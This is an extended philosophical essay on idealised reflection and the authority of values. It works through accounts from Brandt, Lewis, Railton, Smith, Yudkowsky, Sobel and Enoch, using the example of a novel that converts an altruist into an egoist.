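# Whether Values Reached by Idealised Reflection Outrank the Values One Starts With

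## The question and the terms needed to state it

People's values change as they learn, argue and gain experience, and people often come to see their earlier values as mistakes. Many philosophers take this to suggest that the values a person would hold after ideal reflection, which is well informed and free of errors in reasoning, have more authority over what she should do than her current values. The idea belongs partly to ethics, which asks how to live, and partly to metaethics, which asks what judgements of value are about and what could make them true. It is harder to defend if reflection can lead the same person to different sets of values, or if she can come to approve of values she acquired in ways that had little to do with reasons.

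### A novel that makes egoists

Suppose that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, people who ultimately care only about how their own lives go. It contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist, who gives a good part of her salary to strangers because she thinks their welfare is worth caring about, learns that the novel would convert her too. Before reading it, she considers that change brainwashing. If she reads it, she will consider the same change insight, because she will believe she has come to see that she was living by an ideal she had merely taken from others.

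Each description has some support. After reading the novel, the woman knows everything she knew as an altruist, and she also knows the novel. But the altruist could predict that her later self would approve of the conversion, so she learns little from that approval. No false belief caused the change, so she can't settle the matter by finding one. A drug with the same effect would be easier to judge. It would bypass her reasoning, that is, change her values without engaging her capacity to assess reasons for and against them, and most people would discount the result. Reading novels, by contrast, is one of the ordinary ways people find out what matters to them.

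### Values, desires and reflection

A person's values are what she cares about for its own sake, including her judgements of what is good or right. The altruist values the welfare of strangers. She also wants a particular charity to prosper, but only because she believes that it helps them. If she learned that it wasted its money, she would give elsewhere, but her values would be the same. The novel, by contrast, changes whether she cares what charities achieve, but not her beliefs about them.

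Desires are a wider class than values. Someone can want to lie in bed until midday and also want to be rid of that desire. The second desire is about the first, and it shows how a person can have an inclination without endorsing it. Philosophers disagree about whether valuing something requires, beyond desire, a judgement, a desire about one's desires, or a settled pattern of feeling and action. *The Primacy of the Passions* offers an account on which value consists in the order and structure that reflection and deliberation impose on desire. On such a view, the novel could change the altruist's values without giving her any new selfish desires. She already had some but disowned them. After finishing the novel she endorses them, and she would now like to lose the twinge she feels at a famine appeal.

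Reflection can also be actual or hypothetical. Actual reflection takes time and changes the person, who then goes on to act. Hypothetical reflection is reflection that someone would carry out under stated conditions, whether or not she ever does. What it would lead her to value is a fact about her that others might know before she does. Idealised reflection is usually hypothetical, since nobody has time to learn everything relevant. A person's starting values are those she has before idealised reflection, and her idealised values are those she would have at the end of it. The altruist is unusual because she knows exactly what she would value if she read the novel, but she still has to decide what to conclude from that.

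One set of values has authority over another if it should settle what a person does when the two conflict. Values can control what a person does without having this authority. Once the altruist has read the book, her egoism will control her spending, just as a craving controls an addict's, but this does not show whether it should.

### Three meanings of "more authority"

Someone who says that the values a person would reach through idealised reflection have more authority than her starting values may mean that they are better evidence of what is valuable, that they make things valuable for her, or that she should defer to them when she acts. People often make these claims together, and many defences of idealised reflection move from one to another, but a person can hold any of them without the other two.

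Take evidence first. A patient may trust a specialist's diagnosis over her own without supposing that the specialist's opinion gives her the disease. In the same way the altruist may think that reflection improves her eye for what is valuable while denying that it creates any value. She may even decline to act on its verdict, as some invented numbers show. Let exactly one of altruism and egoism be right, with even odds at the outset. Let her present judgement be correct 70% of the time on such questions and her later judgement 80% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the probability that the later one is right is

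(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

So the later judgement is the better evidence. But suppose that donating loses one unit of value if egoism is right, while keeping the money loses ten if altruism is right. The expected loss is then about 0.63 from donating and about 3.7 from keeping the money, so she should go on donating. Assuming independence is generous, since the later self grew out of the earlier one, and some philosophers would object to putting the two losses on one scale, but it can still be sensible to act against the better evidence.

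The claim that her later values make things valuable has a different structure. It treats those values like a parliament's vote, which makes a bill law rather than providing evidence that it is law. On this view, there is no further fact for idealised values to be evidence of. Someone who holds this view need not try to follow her idealised values from day to day, because what makes a choice correct can differ from what a person should consult in making it. For example, a host's party may succeed if he enjoys himself, but he will enjoy himself only if he stops checking whether he is. Similarly, a person who is poor at guessing her idealised values might serve them better by keeping her promises and giving her tenth than by trying to work out what a wiser version of herself would want.

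Deference can also occur on its own. A man of twenty-five decides against a tattoo of his favourite band because he will dislike it at forty-five. It is enough for him that his older self would have to live with the tattoo. He does not think that his older self will have better taste, or that this later taste makes the band bad. On similar grounds, the altruist could defer to her future egoistic self and put some money aside for her, while still thinking her corrupted.

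Someone can also grant that a set of values has authority without being motivated by it. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium of three papers, Michael Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. Someone can know that etiquette requires a reply in the third person to a letter written in the third person and have no wish to comply. Smith thinks that judgements about what is desirable are more closely tied to motivation: a person who judges an act desirable either has some motive to do it or is to that extent irrational. If he is right, the altruist cannot sincerely conclude that egoism is the better way to live and remain wholly unmoved, unless something like exhaustion or despair interferes. But she can easily believe that her later self will reach that conclusion without being moved by this belief.

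### Whether there is an independent truth to check against

How the novel should worry her depends on what makes value judgements true. A realist holds that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, before or after reflection, so for her the question is whether reflection is reliable. If the welfare of strangers matters, the converted readers no longer recognise this, however clear things seem to them. If it doesn't, the altruist was wrong all along. The realist supposes that there is a fact to learn here, though she may never learn it, because she can check only by reflecting more. An anti-realist, in the sense relevant here, denies that there is any such independent truth. She can still reject a conversion that rests on a false report or a contradiction, but by stipulation the novel contains neither. She can then appeal only to attitudes, whether the altruist's, the egoist's,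 or those of some further self who has read the novel and much else.

Realists and idealising subjectivists can agree that something is valuable exactly when an ideally reflective person would value it. They disagree about which fact explains the other. The realist says that such a person would value friendship because friendship is valuable. Idealising subjectivism is the view that something is valuable for a person because her idealised self would value it. David Lewis's symposium paper, reprinted as Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, defends the closely related view that values are all and only the things we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis calls his theory subjective because it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, but it allows that we can be wrong about value, since what we value now may not be what we would value in ideal conditions.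 He says the theory does not quite imply that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different, but admits that it comes "too close for comfort". He leaves open, among other questions, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The altruist needs both answers before she can use the definition to decide whether to trust the egoist she might become.

Reversing the explanation creates a problem, which Enoch (2005) illustrates with a wristwatch in *Why idealize?*. We have good reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the reading, and a weak battery can make the reading wrong. If the reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and that reason would disappear. Similarly, an anti-realist who says that our responses make things valuable needs some other reason to prefer the responses of an informed and careful person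 to those that people actually have. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later paper in the same dispute, points out that philosophers drawn to such views rarely let all of our actual responses count and instead privilege some. A realist can justify this by saying that some responses are more likely to be right, but it is much less obvious how an anti-realist can justify it.

### Why reflection might not give one answer

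When we speak of "the" values a person would reach, we assume that there is only one such set. This assumption can fail because the result depends on the route she takes, because it depends on where she starts, or because nobody has said clearly what the process is. To keep these apart, let V be her starting values, and let r be a route through a fixed body of information, meaning the order in which she takes it in and the way she reasons about it. Let F(V, r) be the values she ends with.

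Path dependence means that the same starting values and information lead to different final values depending on the route. Formally, there are two acceptable routes, r₁ and r₂, for which F(V, r₁) differs from F(V, r₂). For example, a student might spend one summer on a farm and another at a newspaper. If she goes to the farm first, she learns to value quiet and then finds the newsroom frantic. If she goes to the newspaper first, she learns to value being where things happen and then finds the farm boring. By the second autumn she has spent a summer in each place either way, but the life she wants depends on which came first.

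Starting-point dependence means that different starting values lead to different final values even when the reflection r is flawless, so F(V₁, r) differs from F(V₂, r). Two brothers discover that a cousin has been cheating on his taxes. One has always cared most about fairness and the other about loyalty to family. They go over the same facts, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether to report him. This can happen even if the order in which they heard the facts made no difference to either brother's conclusion.

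Vagueness is a defect in the description of the process. Suppose seven cousins agree to choose a holiday by "a fair vote". Three rank the coast first, then the mountains, then the city. Two rank the mountains first, then the city, then the coast, and two rank the city first, then the mountains, then the coast. If each votes only for their favourite, the coast wins with three votes. If they compare the places in pairs, the mountains beat the coast by four to three and the city by five to two. Their preferences are definite, but they never agreed on a voting method. Instructions such as "reflect carefully" or "remove your biases" likewise leave F itself unspecified.

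More exact wording removes vagueness but not path dependence. One could stipulate that an ideal reader reads all books in alphabetical order by author. The procedure would then give a single verdict, but the student's problem would remain, because a different alphabet might have led to a different verdict. The stipulation gives no reason to trust the order chosen.

Social scientists faced similar confusions earlier. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had become a fashionable way of saying that history matters, and proposed stricter definitions. He reserved it for processes in which the order of past events makes a difference. He used "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", for processes in which it matters which events occurred but not in what order. He also excluded sensitivity to initial conditions, a term from chaos theory for deterministic systems in which small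 differences at the start can greatly change what follows. Starting-point dependence is broader than that, since the brothers plainly disagreed at the outset and nothing had to magnify their disagreement. In debates about values, path dependence is also slightly broader than in Page's usage, because it covers the manner of reflection as well as the order.

Page also notes that history can affect what happens at a given moment without affecting where a process settles in the long run. His example is early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in one period depended on who had held it before, but over time each man held it about equally often. A change of values might work the same way. The novel makes the altruist an egoist next month, but she might not remain one after reading its critics, nursing a dying parent and thinking the matter through.

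We can test for path dependence by comparing a twin who reads the novel first with one who reads it last, once both have read everything. Comparing her with a twin who never reads it would not establish path dependence, because the twins would have different information. If the twins who have read everything end with the same values, their routes have converged, and the early egoism was a stage. If their values differ, each may have reached a reflective equilibrium, a state in which her judgements and principles fit together after she has revised each in the light of the other. Each may also think the novel misled her sister.

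## What counts as idealised reflection

Whether either twin has reflected ideally depends on what ideal reflection requires, which philosophers have described in quite different ways. Each of the main accounts starts with something about an actual person, specifies how to change it, and takes an attitude of the changed person as the result. Most resemble what Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, calls the full information account, which appeals to what a person would want if she knew what the world and her options were really like. He traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who ranked one thing above another for a person if she would prefer it once fully acquainted with both. The accounts differ on what she needs besides information and on which of her resulting attitudes should count.

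### Facts and imagination

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposes testing desires one at a time. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they could affect the desire. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", though it needs no therapist, and he excluded praise, blame and reward so that only the facts would have any influence. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. Suppose a woman who grew up poor wants money for its own sake, far more than she could ever spend. Whenever she feels the desire for more, she pictures her savings and reminds herself that she will never go hungry again. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the therapy as an attempt to modify associations like hers, which people pick up in childhood through conditioning.

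Brandt's patient doesn't have to know everything, but she must consider what Brandt calls "all available relevant information" (Velleman 1988). For Brandt, information is available if it belongs to the science of the person's day or rests on publicly accessible evidence, and relevant if thinking about it would change the desire. The difficulty is that this makes relevance a matter of cause and effect. A medical student who keeps picturing an open abdomen may lose her wish to be a surgeon out of disgust, although she has learned nothing that counts against being one. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects more generally that Brandt conflates conditioning with deliberation, so his test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but doesn't settle which are rational.

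Lewis defines a value as something we would value under ideal conditions. To value something, in his sense, is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A couple thinking of retiring to the coast would have to imagine February there, and the long drive to their grandchildren, in as much detail as the mornings on the beach. Living there is one of their values if they would then want to want it. If the husband still longed for the sea but wished he didn't, living by it would not be among his values.

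Imagining can also create desires. Sobel mentions someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but who would love it. Full acquaintance with the taste would give him a desire for it, which a procedure that only removed existing desires would not do.

### The ideal self as an advisor

Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) changes the person more drastically. Railton gives an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information, including complete knowledge of himself, and calls the result A+. A+ then advises A. Metapsychology's review of Railton's collected papers, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, quotes him as asking what A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want".

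In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels wretched, and wants a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear liquids. Railton describes himself as a realist, by which he means that facts about Lonnie's body and dispositions settle what is good for him, whether or not anyone has noticed. What is good for Lonnie still depends on what he is like, so a traveller with a different constitution might do well to drink the milk.

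What A+ would want for himself can be wrong for A, because the changes that make A+ ideal also put him in a different situation. Consider a man who cannot stop drinking once he starts. His idealised self reasons perfectly and has no trouble stopping, so he would like a glass of wine with dinner. But he would want the actual man to keep no wine in the house, because the actual man would not stop at one glass. Similarly, someone lost in a strange town would do well to buy a map. Her fully informed self already knows every street and has no use for one, but would certainly recommend it to her. A theory that told A to do whatever A+ would want for himself would commit what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, which is to explain a fact about someone by asking what would be true under a condition that would itself change the fact.

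Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, restates Railton's test as the claim that X is good for A if A+, the fully rational and informed version of A, wants the actual A to desire X. Read literally, this fails where wanting something affects whether one gets it. Many insomniacs lie awake because they are trying to sleep. If A is one of them, A+ might want him to want to stay awake, since he would then fall asleep, but staying awake isn't good for him. The natural repair is to ask what A+ would want to happen to A, and to treat A's wants as one of the things A+ can recommend for their effects.

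It is also unclear why A+ should care about A, since a being with unlimited powers might find A's pleasures too slight to bother with. Railton has A+ consider what he would want if he found himself in A's actual condition, which gives A+ a stake in the answer. But he may not be well placed to judge it. A concert pianist who learns that she will wake tomorrow with only a beginner's skill may be too dismayed at the loss to care which beginner's pieces she gets to play, though a real beginner has good reason to prefer some to others.

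Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) keeps the advisor but adds requirements. The input is everything a person desires, together with her circumstances. The operation removes her false beliefs, supplies the relevant true ones, and has her deliberate correctly, which includes looking for a more coherent and unified set of desires. The output is what this fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. Someone who wants to help flood victims, a sick neighbour and an injured stray might find that a general concern for suffering makes sense of all three desires. That concern would extend to people she had never cared about, such as prisoners. She might also lose a desire that fits with nothing else she wants.

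Smith said in his paper for the symposium with Lewis that their theories did not compete, because he was analysing moral rightness and Lewis was analysing value in general. But their procedures differ. Lewis requires imagination and leaves unruly desires alone unless imagining changes them, while Smith thinks reason should correct disunity among a person's desires. Smith also believes that all fully rational people would want the same things, which Sobel and many others doubt.

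### Extrapolating many people at once

Yudkowsky (2004) proposes the most elaborate procedure in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which discusses what goal to give an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. The machine would first work out what humanity would want under better conditions. From detailed knowledge of people's minds, it would predict what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then find what these wishes agree on, weighting them by how strong and settled they are, so that a minor and confused preference of 60% of people might not prevail against a strong and clear one held by 10%.

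Two of these conditions have no close counterpart in the other accounts. The first extrapolates each person according to her own wishes about her character, so someone who hopes to become less spiteful is extrapolated as less spiteful, but someone content with her spite may keep it. The second makes reflection social. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a mistake to extrapolate who someone would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell, because people improve partly through argument and company.

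He also treats the result as a matter of degree. He calls unpredictability in what someone would want "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree; at medium distance she would need a long education first; at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. He suggests that distance should weaken recommendations faster than it weakens warnings. For example, if our very remote selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't follow, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Later in the paper he treats such rules as only optional features of a pleasant future, because he thinks the initial procedure should be able to rewrite itself fairly easily.

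### What "because" adds

Idealising subjectivism is the view that something is intrinsically valuable for a person if and only if, and because, she would have a certain evaluative attitude towards it after a certain idealisation procedure. "Intrinsically" means for its own sake, and "for a person" means that the value gives her reasons to act, whether or not it gives anyone else any. The attitude might be wanting, wanting to want, or endorsing, and the procedure might be any of those above.

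Without the words "and because", a realist could accept the definition too. A theory can easily leave this unclear, as the two readings of Brandt in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* show. On the reading the chapter calls democratic, surviving the therapy makes a desire rational, whatever the reason it survived. On the elite reading, surviving shows that the desire was already rational. Both readings would count the same desires as rational, but only the democratic one fits idealising subjectivism. On that reading, it's hard to dismiss a desire that survives because of a stubborn childhood fixation.

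The word "because" also limits how a subjectivist can choose the procedure. She can't choose it for its accuracy, for the reason Enoch's wristwatch illustrates. Nor can she simply require that it leave the person's real values intact, since the procedure is supposed to determine which of the person's conflicting wants, half-held principles and habits of feeling count. A family that replaces a careless trustee with a shrewder one can check that he still pays the charity named in the will, but a person's mind contains no such document to check the procedure against.

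### Mistakes about means and changes of ends

Supporters of idealisation usually begin with cases in which someone is plainly making a mistake, like the eight below. In some of these, the person is wrong about how to get what she already cares about, while in others idealisation changes what she cares about.

| Present attitude | What idealisation does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A man takes his puppy to the park to make it happy. | He learns that it is a robot with no feelings. | Means |
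| A woman is passionate about a cause. | She learns that her passion came from a wish to impress a friend, and disowns it. | Ends |
| A woman wants to raise the average level of welfare. | She learns what this goal implies and decides to raise the total instead. | Ends |
| A man plans to buy a grand piano with money that he knows could save several lives. | He imagines those lives vividly and donates the money. | Ends |
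| A man pinned by a boulder will die unless he cuts off his hand, and can't face doing it. | He considers the matter calmly and wants to do it. | Partly means |
| A traveller prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. | She sees that this can cost her money, and puts the cities in order. | Partly means |
| A man thinks that he must ruin a suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the cases don't differ morally. | He sees the conflict and decides that they do differ. | Ends |
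| A woman wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't want this. | Her wish wins, and the desire goes. | Ends |

The puppy's owner is easy to correct. He goes to the park only because he believes the trip makes a creature with feelings happy. It doesn't, and he still wants to make such a creature happy, so the trip is a waste of time by a standard he already accepts. The argument does not depend on ranking his desires or trusting some later version of him. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, gives an example with the same structure, in which someone wants the drink in front of him because he thinks it is a gin and tonic, when it is actually petrol and tonic.

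In the travel case, this kind of argument can show that the traveller has made a mistake, but not how she should correct it. Suppose she has a ticket to Los Angeles and will pay $10 for any swap she prefers. She pays to exchange it for a ticket to San Francisco, pays again for one to New York, and pays a third time to get the Los Angeles ticket back. She has lost $30 and holds the ticket she began with. Since she wants to keep her money, she has made a mistake about means. Reversing any one of her three preferences would give her a consistent order, but each reversal puts a different city first, and the loss gives her no reason to choose one reversal over another. She could also keep all three preferences and stop trading.

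The man under the boulder is similar. If he already cares more about his life than his hand, calm helps him act on that priority. But if in his terror he cares most about not being cut, calm changes his priority. We may be glad of the change, but to call it a correction we need a reason to prefer his calm judgement to his frightened one, and the two don't differ on any fact.

The remaining cases depend on such preferences throughout. The average utilitarian learns that her principle favours adding miserable people to a still more miserable population, because this raises the average. She finds that intolerable, but someone more attached to the principle could accept this and keep the principle. The piano buyer knew from the start how many lives were at stake. If he had spent the same hour imagining the piano, he might have wanted it even more. The man with the suit has to give up at least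 one of his three judgements, but logic doesn't determine which. The woman who learns where her passion came from has learned nothing about the cause itself, and she could remain committed to it, as many doctors are devoted to medicine despite first choosing it to please a parent.

The sadistic desire seems easier, because almost everyone thinks the woman would be better off without it. But we may think so mainly because we dislike sadism, rather than because she wishes to be rid of it. A debt collector might pity the families he evicts and wish he didn't, because he thinks pity is weakness. A procedure that removes whatever people wish to be rid of will remove his pity as well as her sadism. Anyone who wants a different result for him needs a reason that applies to only one of the two cases.

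Yudkowsky thinks the two kinds of change are closer than this suggests. In his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred also decides to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but he actually hates him, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would regard regret after such a change much as we regard Fred's regret on opening the empty box. But predictable regret can't be enough, since the altruist who reads the novel will predictably regret her donations. Fred's decision to kill Steve is a more persuasive example because he already believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, so the decision fails by a standard he holds now. That standard still competes with his hatred, though, whereas nothing competed with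 his desire for the diamond.

All the main accounts of idealised reflection supply information, which corrects a person's mistakes about the means to her ends. They can also change the ends themselves. Brandt's therapy can remove her desire for something she wanted for its own sake, imagination can lead her to want something new for its own sake, and Smith's search for unity can do both. An argument for correcting her mistakes does not by itself justify changing her ends, even if one procedure produces both changes.

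### Procedural and substantive idealisation

An idealisation is substantive if it requires the ideal person to value particular things because they are worth valuing. It is procedural if it specifies how she must think, for instance consistently and with accurate beliefs, without ruling out any outcome in advance. Sobel holds that a subjectivist must idealise procedurally, because someone who requires the ideal person to value what is worthy assumes that some things are worthy regardless of anyone's attitudes.

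A procedural account can't exclude egoism at the outset. At most, it can turn out that an altruist whom the novel had made an egoist would not remain an egoist after reading and thinking enough. A substantive account could stipulate that no ideal person is indifferent to strangers. It would then be certain to reject the novel's effect, but only because of the stipulation. Someone who doubted that the welfare of strangers matters would learn nothing from hearing that her ideal self cares about it, because her ideal self was defined as a person who does.

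Procedural accounts are neutral about what people value, which leads to some strange results. Sobel lists examples that philosophers have invented to show this, including John Rawls's man who wants above all to count blades of grass, and Derek Parfit's person who, even after perfect deliberation, has no motivation to avoid future agony. If such people are well informed and consistent, a purely procedural account implies that their aims are good for them. A subjectivist can reply that real people who reflected would almost never end up like this. Even if so, anyone who thinks that future agony is bad even for a person who doesn't mind it will still think the account gives the wrong answer.

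The requirement that a procedure rule out no outcome is also too weak. Sobel points out that a theory could give authority to whatever a person wants on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin, without assuming that any particular thing is worth wanting. He therefore adds that the procedure must be well designed to reveal what the person really cares about, which is why he favours attitudes that respond to things as they are. He allows that a person can be wrong to deny that the procedure does this. This second requirement works well in the petrol case, where the false belief plainly hides what the drinker really wants. How to apply it to the debt collector, whose pity and contempt for pity are both sincere, is less clear.

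Several conditions that people often put on ideal reflection don't fit clearly into either kind. Requiring vivid imagination doesn't specify an outcome, but it probably favours people whose suffering is easy to picture over people who are only a statistic. Freedom from bias is largely a rule of method when applied to beliefs, because a biased estimate of a distance can differ from the actual distance. It is harder to say what counts as a bias in values. A judge who favours her own children in court is biased, but most people would think a mother who cares no more for her own children than for anyone else's lacks something. Anyone who requires the ideal self to be unbiased therefore has to say which attachments that self would lose, which is hard to do without taking a view about what is worth caring about.

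## Why idealised values might outrank present ones

An argument for giving idealised values authority must cover changes in a person's ends as well as corrections about means. Two arguments are common: one starts from the mistakes behind people's present values, and the other from their readiness to accept correction.

### The argument from error

1. A person's present values rest partly on ignorance and confusion.
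2. Idealised reflection removes the ignorance and confusion.
3. Values that don't rest on ignorance and confusion have more authority than values that do.
4. So her idealised values have more authority than her present ones.

Few people would deny the first premise, since most of us can name something we cared about at sixteen only because we knew so little. But a value that depends on a mistake isn't necessarily mistaken itself. Suppose a nurse is devoted to her patients and wrongly believes that most of them recover. If she learned the truth, she would lose heart and stop caring about them. Her devotion depends on a false belief, but that belief was never her reason for thinking the patients mattered.

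The second premise leaves out any effects of reflection besides removing mistakes. Reflection may change a person's values in other ways, just as a restorer who cleans a portrait may also repaint the mouth. The argument supports her new values only to the extent that she holds them because reflection removed some of her mistakes.

A realist can defend the third premise by saying that ignorant and confused people are more likely to be wrong about what is valuable, but a subjectivist needs another defence.

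### The argument from a person's own standards

1. A person treats her present values as open to correction, and she has standards for what counts as correcting them.
2. Idealised reflection applies those standards more fully than she can.
3. Someone who follows the results of applying her own standards stays loyal to her present outlook.
4. So a person who defers to her idealised values stays loyal to her present outlook.

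This argument doesn't depend on an independent truth about value. It also answers the worry that an idealised self is a stranger giving orders. A novelist is still the author of her book if she asks her editor to make the cuts she would make herself on a fresh reading.

The editor's permission has limits. If he turns her tragedy into a comedy, she can object, even if she would have liked the comedy after living with it for a year. She asked him to find faults by her standards, and she didn't agree in advance to whatever she might later enjoy. The altruist is in the same position. She will give up a charity if she learns that it wastes her money, and perhaps a moral principle if someone shows her that it has absurd consequences. That doesn't commit her to whatever she would believe after reading more. One of her present standards may even be that a way of thinking has gone wrong if it leaves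 people indifferent to famine.

Standards also differ from person to person. Sobel reports that Bernard Williams justified idealisation by claiming that any rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed. Sobel rejects this justification, and some people do seem to lack the interest. A widow may, after careful thought, prefer never to learn whether her husband was faithful. The argument works best for people who want to know more and have few firm convictions at stake. A student with no settled view about whether we owe anything to people who don't yet exist risks little by reflecting, but someone who has organised her life around an answer could lose something she now thinks worth keeping.

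### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

Enoch uses the example of a wristwatch to argue that subjectivists cannot use the realist's defence of idealisation. He then considers other defences they might offer and finds most of them inadequate.

She might say that idealising gives the right verdicts. If a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart but the marriage would make them both miserable, a theory based on her actual desires implies that it would be good for her, while one based on informed desires doesn't. Enoch replies that countless theories could match our verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. She might instead follow Lewis and appeal to ordinary practice. People who wonder whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully and then trust their reactions more. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there is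 an independent fact to get right.

Finally, she could concede that ordinary thought about value is realist, and propose a revised way of thinking that keeps as much of it as possible. Enoch allows that his argument doesn't defeat this revisionary view. Sobel points out that this weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, because Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

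Enoch also thinks that subjectivists have a natural reason to stop at actual desires. Much of subjectivism's appeal is that it ties a person's good to what moves her, and her actual desires are what move her. But a theory that counts every actual desire has hopelessly implausible implications. In his view, then, subjectivists have no good reason to idealise desires, even though doing so would improve their theory.

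Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between spoonfuls, come equally hungry to each, and taste the flavours in different orders in case toothpaste spoils the first. We could do this double-blind, with no idea which flavour would win. We can take these precautions to give her an accurate impression of each flavour without assuming that she ought to prefer a particular one. Sobel thinks idealisation does the same for lives. It is meant to give a person what Henry Sidgwick called "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what an option would be like. As with the watch, there is an independent truth to get right, but this truth is about what the options are like, not how good they are. Sobel says that without the forecast, a person in a sense wants the option only as she falsely imagines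 it, not as it is.

He also denies that subjectivists should start from actual desires. A traveller who asks the locals where to eat doesn't regard the desires she will form after hearing their answer as alien. She may well feel more alienated from some desires she already has, such as a craving she is trying to lose. Yet the view Enoch treats as the default would count those desires too.

One objection is that the taster always wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so she only learns from tasting how to get it. Donald Hubin's theory similarly gives authority to a person's actual intrinsic desires and uses information only to work out how to satisfy them. Sobel argues that Enoch can't make this objection, because Enoch thinks singling out intrinsic desires needs justification as much as idealising does. Others can still make it. If Hubin is right, the ice cream case doesn't show that information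 may also change what a person wants for its own sake.

Sobel's forecast is nevertheless a useful test of what idealised reflection should include. If the altruist learns nothing new from the novel about what her donations achieve or what she could buy with the money, it adds nothing to the forecast and she can leave it out. But the novel may convey vividly what it is like to live for oneself, and that depends on who is living that life. It would be comfortable for the egoist and empty for the altruist. Telling her to imagine accurately what it would be like for her doesn't settle whether she should imagine living it as an altruist or as an egoist.

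Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he again asks for a reason to privilege some responses over others. Such a reason is hardest to find where idealisation does more than inform the person. If she needs only to know what her options are like, that gives no reason to make her more coherent, more dispassionate or kinder, unless these changes help her know it. In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen similarly argues that Sobel's reply justifies at most one part of idealisation, and only in theories of what is good for a person, not in theories of moral or aesthetic value. An altruist, for example, cares about a stranger's recovery in a distant hospital, though she may never experience anything as a result.

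Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argued in a talk that critics and defenders have both overlooked how much the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can differ. He thinks the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If a man says on Monday that his work matters most to him and on Friday that his children do, we may need some idealisation just to say what he values now. This is very different from working out what he would value if he knew everything, and it fits the argument from a person's own standards more closely.

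### Practical problems and the analogy with colour

Kauppinen's own answer to Enoch draws on David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their first reactions run into what they themselves consider trouble. They quarrel, ruin their health, get bored, and choose wallpaper they soon can't stand. So they learn to discount some reactions and trust others, including other people's. For Kauppinen, an ideal perspective is the one that most reliably avoids a given kind of trouble. To live together without constant conflict, we adopt the viewpoint of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator. For lasting pleasure in books and music, we trust an experienced and unprejudiced critic, and for our long-term interests, a well-informed version of ourselves. An imaginary pop star, Lady Giga, can therefore deserve the critic's admiration for her clothes but not the spectator's, because of how she treats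 her assistants.

This gives subjectivists a reason to idealise without assuming an independent truth. People already want to avoid these troubles, and some ways of reacting avoid them better than others. The same reason applies to impartiality as well as information, because impartiality helps prevent quarrels even between people who agree on every fact.

Kauppinen's account is less helpful when a change of values also changes what counts as a problem. Before reading the novel, the altruist would be dismayed to find herself indifferent to a famine, but afterwards she would be dismayed at how much she had given away. The spectator may disapprove of her conversion while her well-informed self welcomes it. Kauppinen accepts that solving one kind of problem can cause another, but his account doesn't provide the ranking of perspectives she would need to decide whose advice to follow.

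In *Normative reasons*, Marko Jurjako, a philosopher at the University of Rijeka, defends idealisation by comparing reasons with colours. A white shirt looks orange under a street lamp. Someone who believes that being white is just looking white to people can still say that the lamp is misleading, because she means people with ordinary eyesight in daylight. She can therefore distinguish the shirt's colour from how it looks under the lamp, while still holding that colour depends on how we see. Jurjako argues that a theory on which reasons depend on our responses can answer Enoch if it too can distinguish appearance from reality.

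The comparison shows that an idealised response needn't track something wholly independent of responses, but it doesn't show which conditions to choose. For colour, the conditions are daylight and ordinary eyesight, which are familiar and in which people mostly agree. The closest equivalent for values might be the judgement of an ordinary person who has slept well, which falls far short of knowing everything. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, also doubts that the two kinds of response are alike. He argues against Michael Smith's view that moral reasons are those that would motivate ideal agents. A shirt is disposed to produce a certain perception in us, and seeing its colour is a response to that disposition. But a responsible person deciding what morality requires, such as the brother deciding whether to report his cousin, has to weigh several considerations against each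 other rather than wait for the facts to produce a verdict in him.

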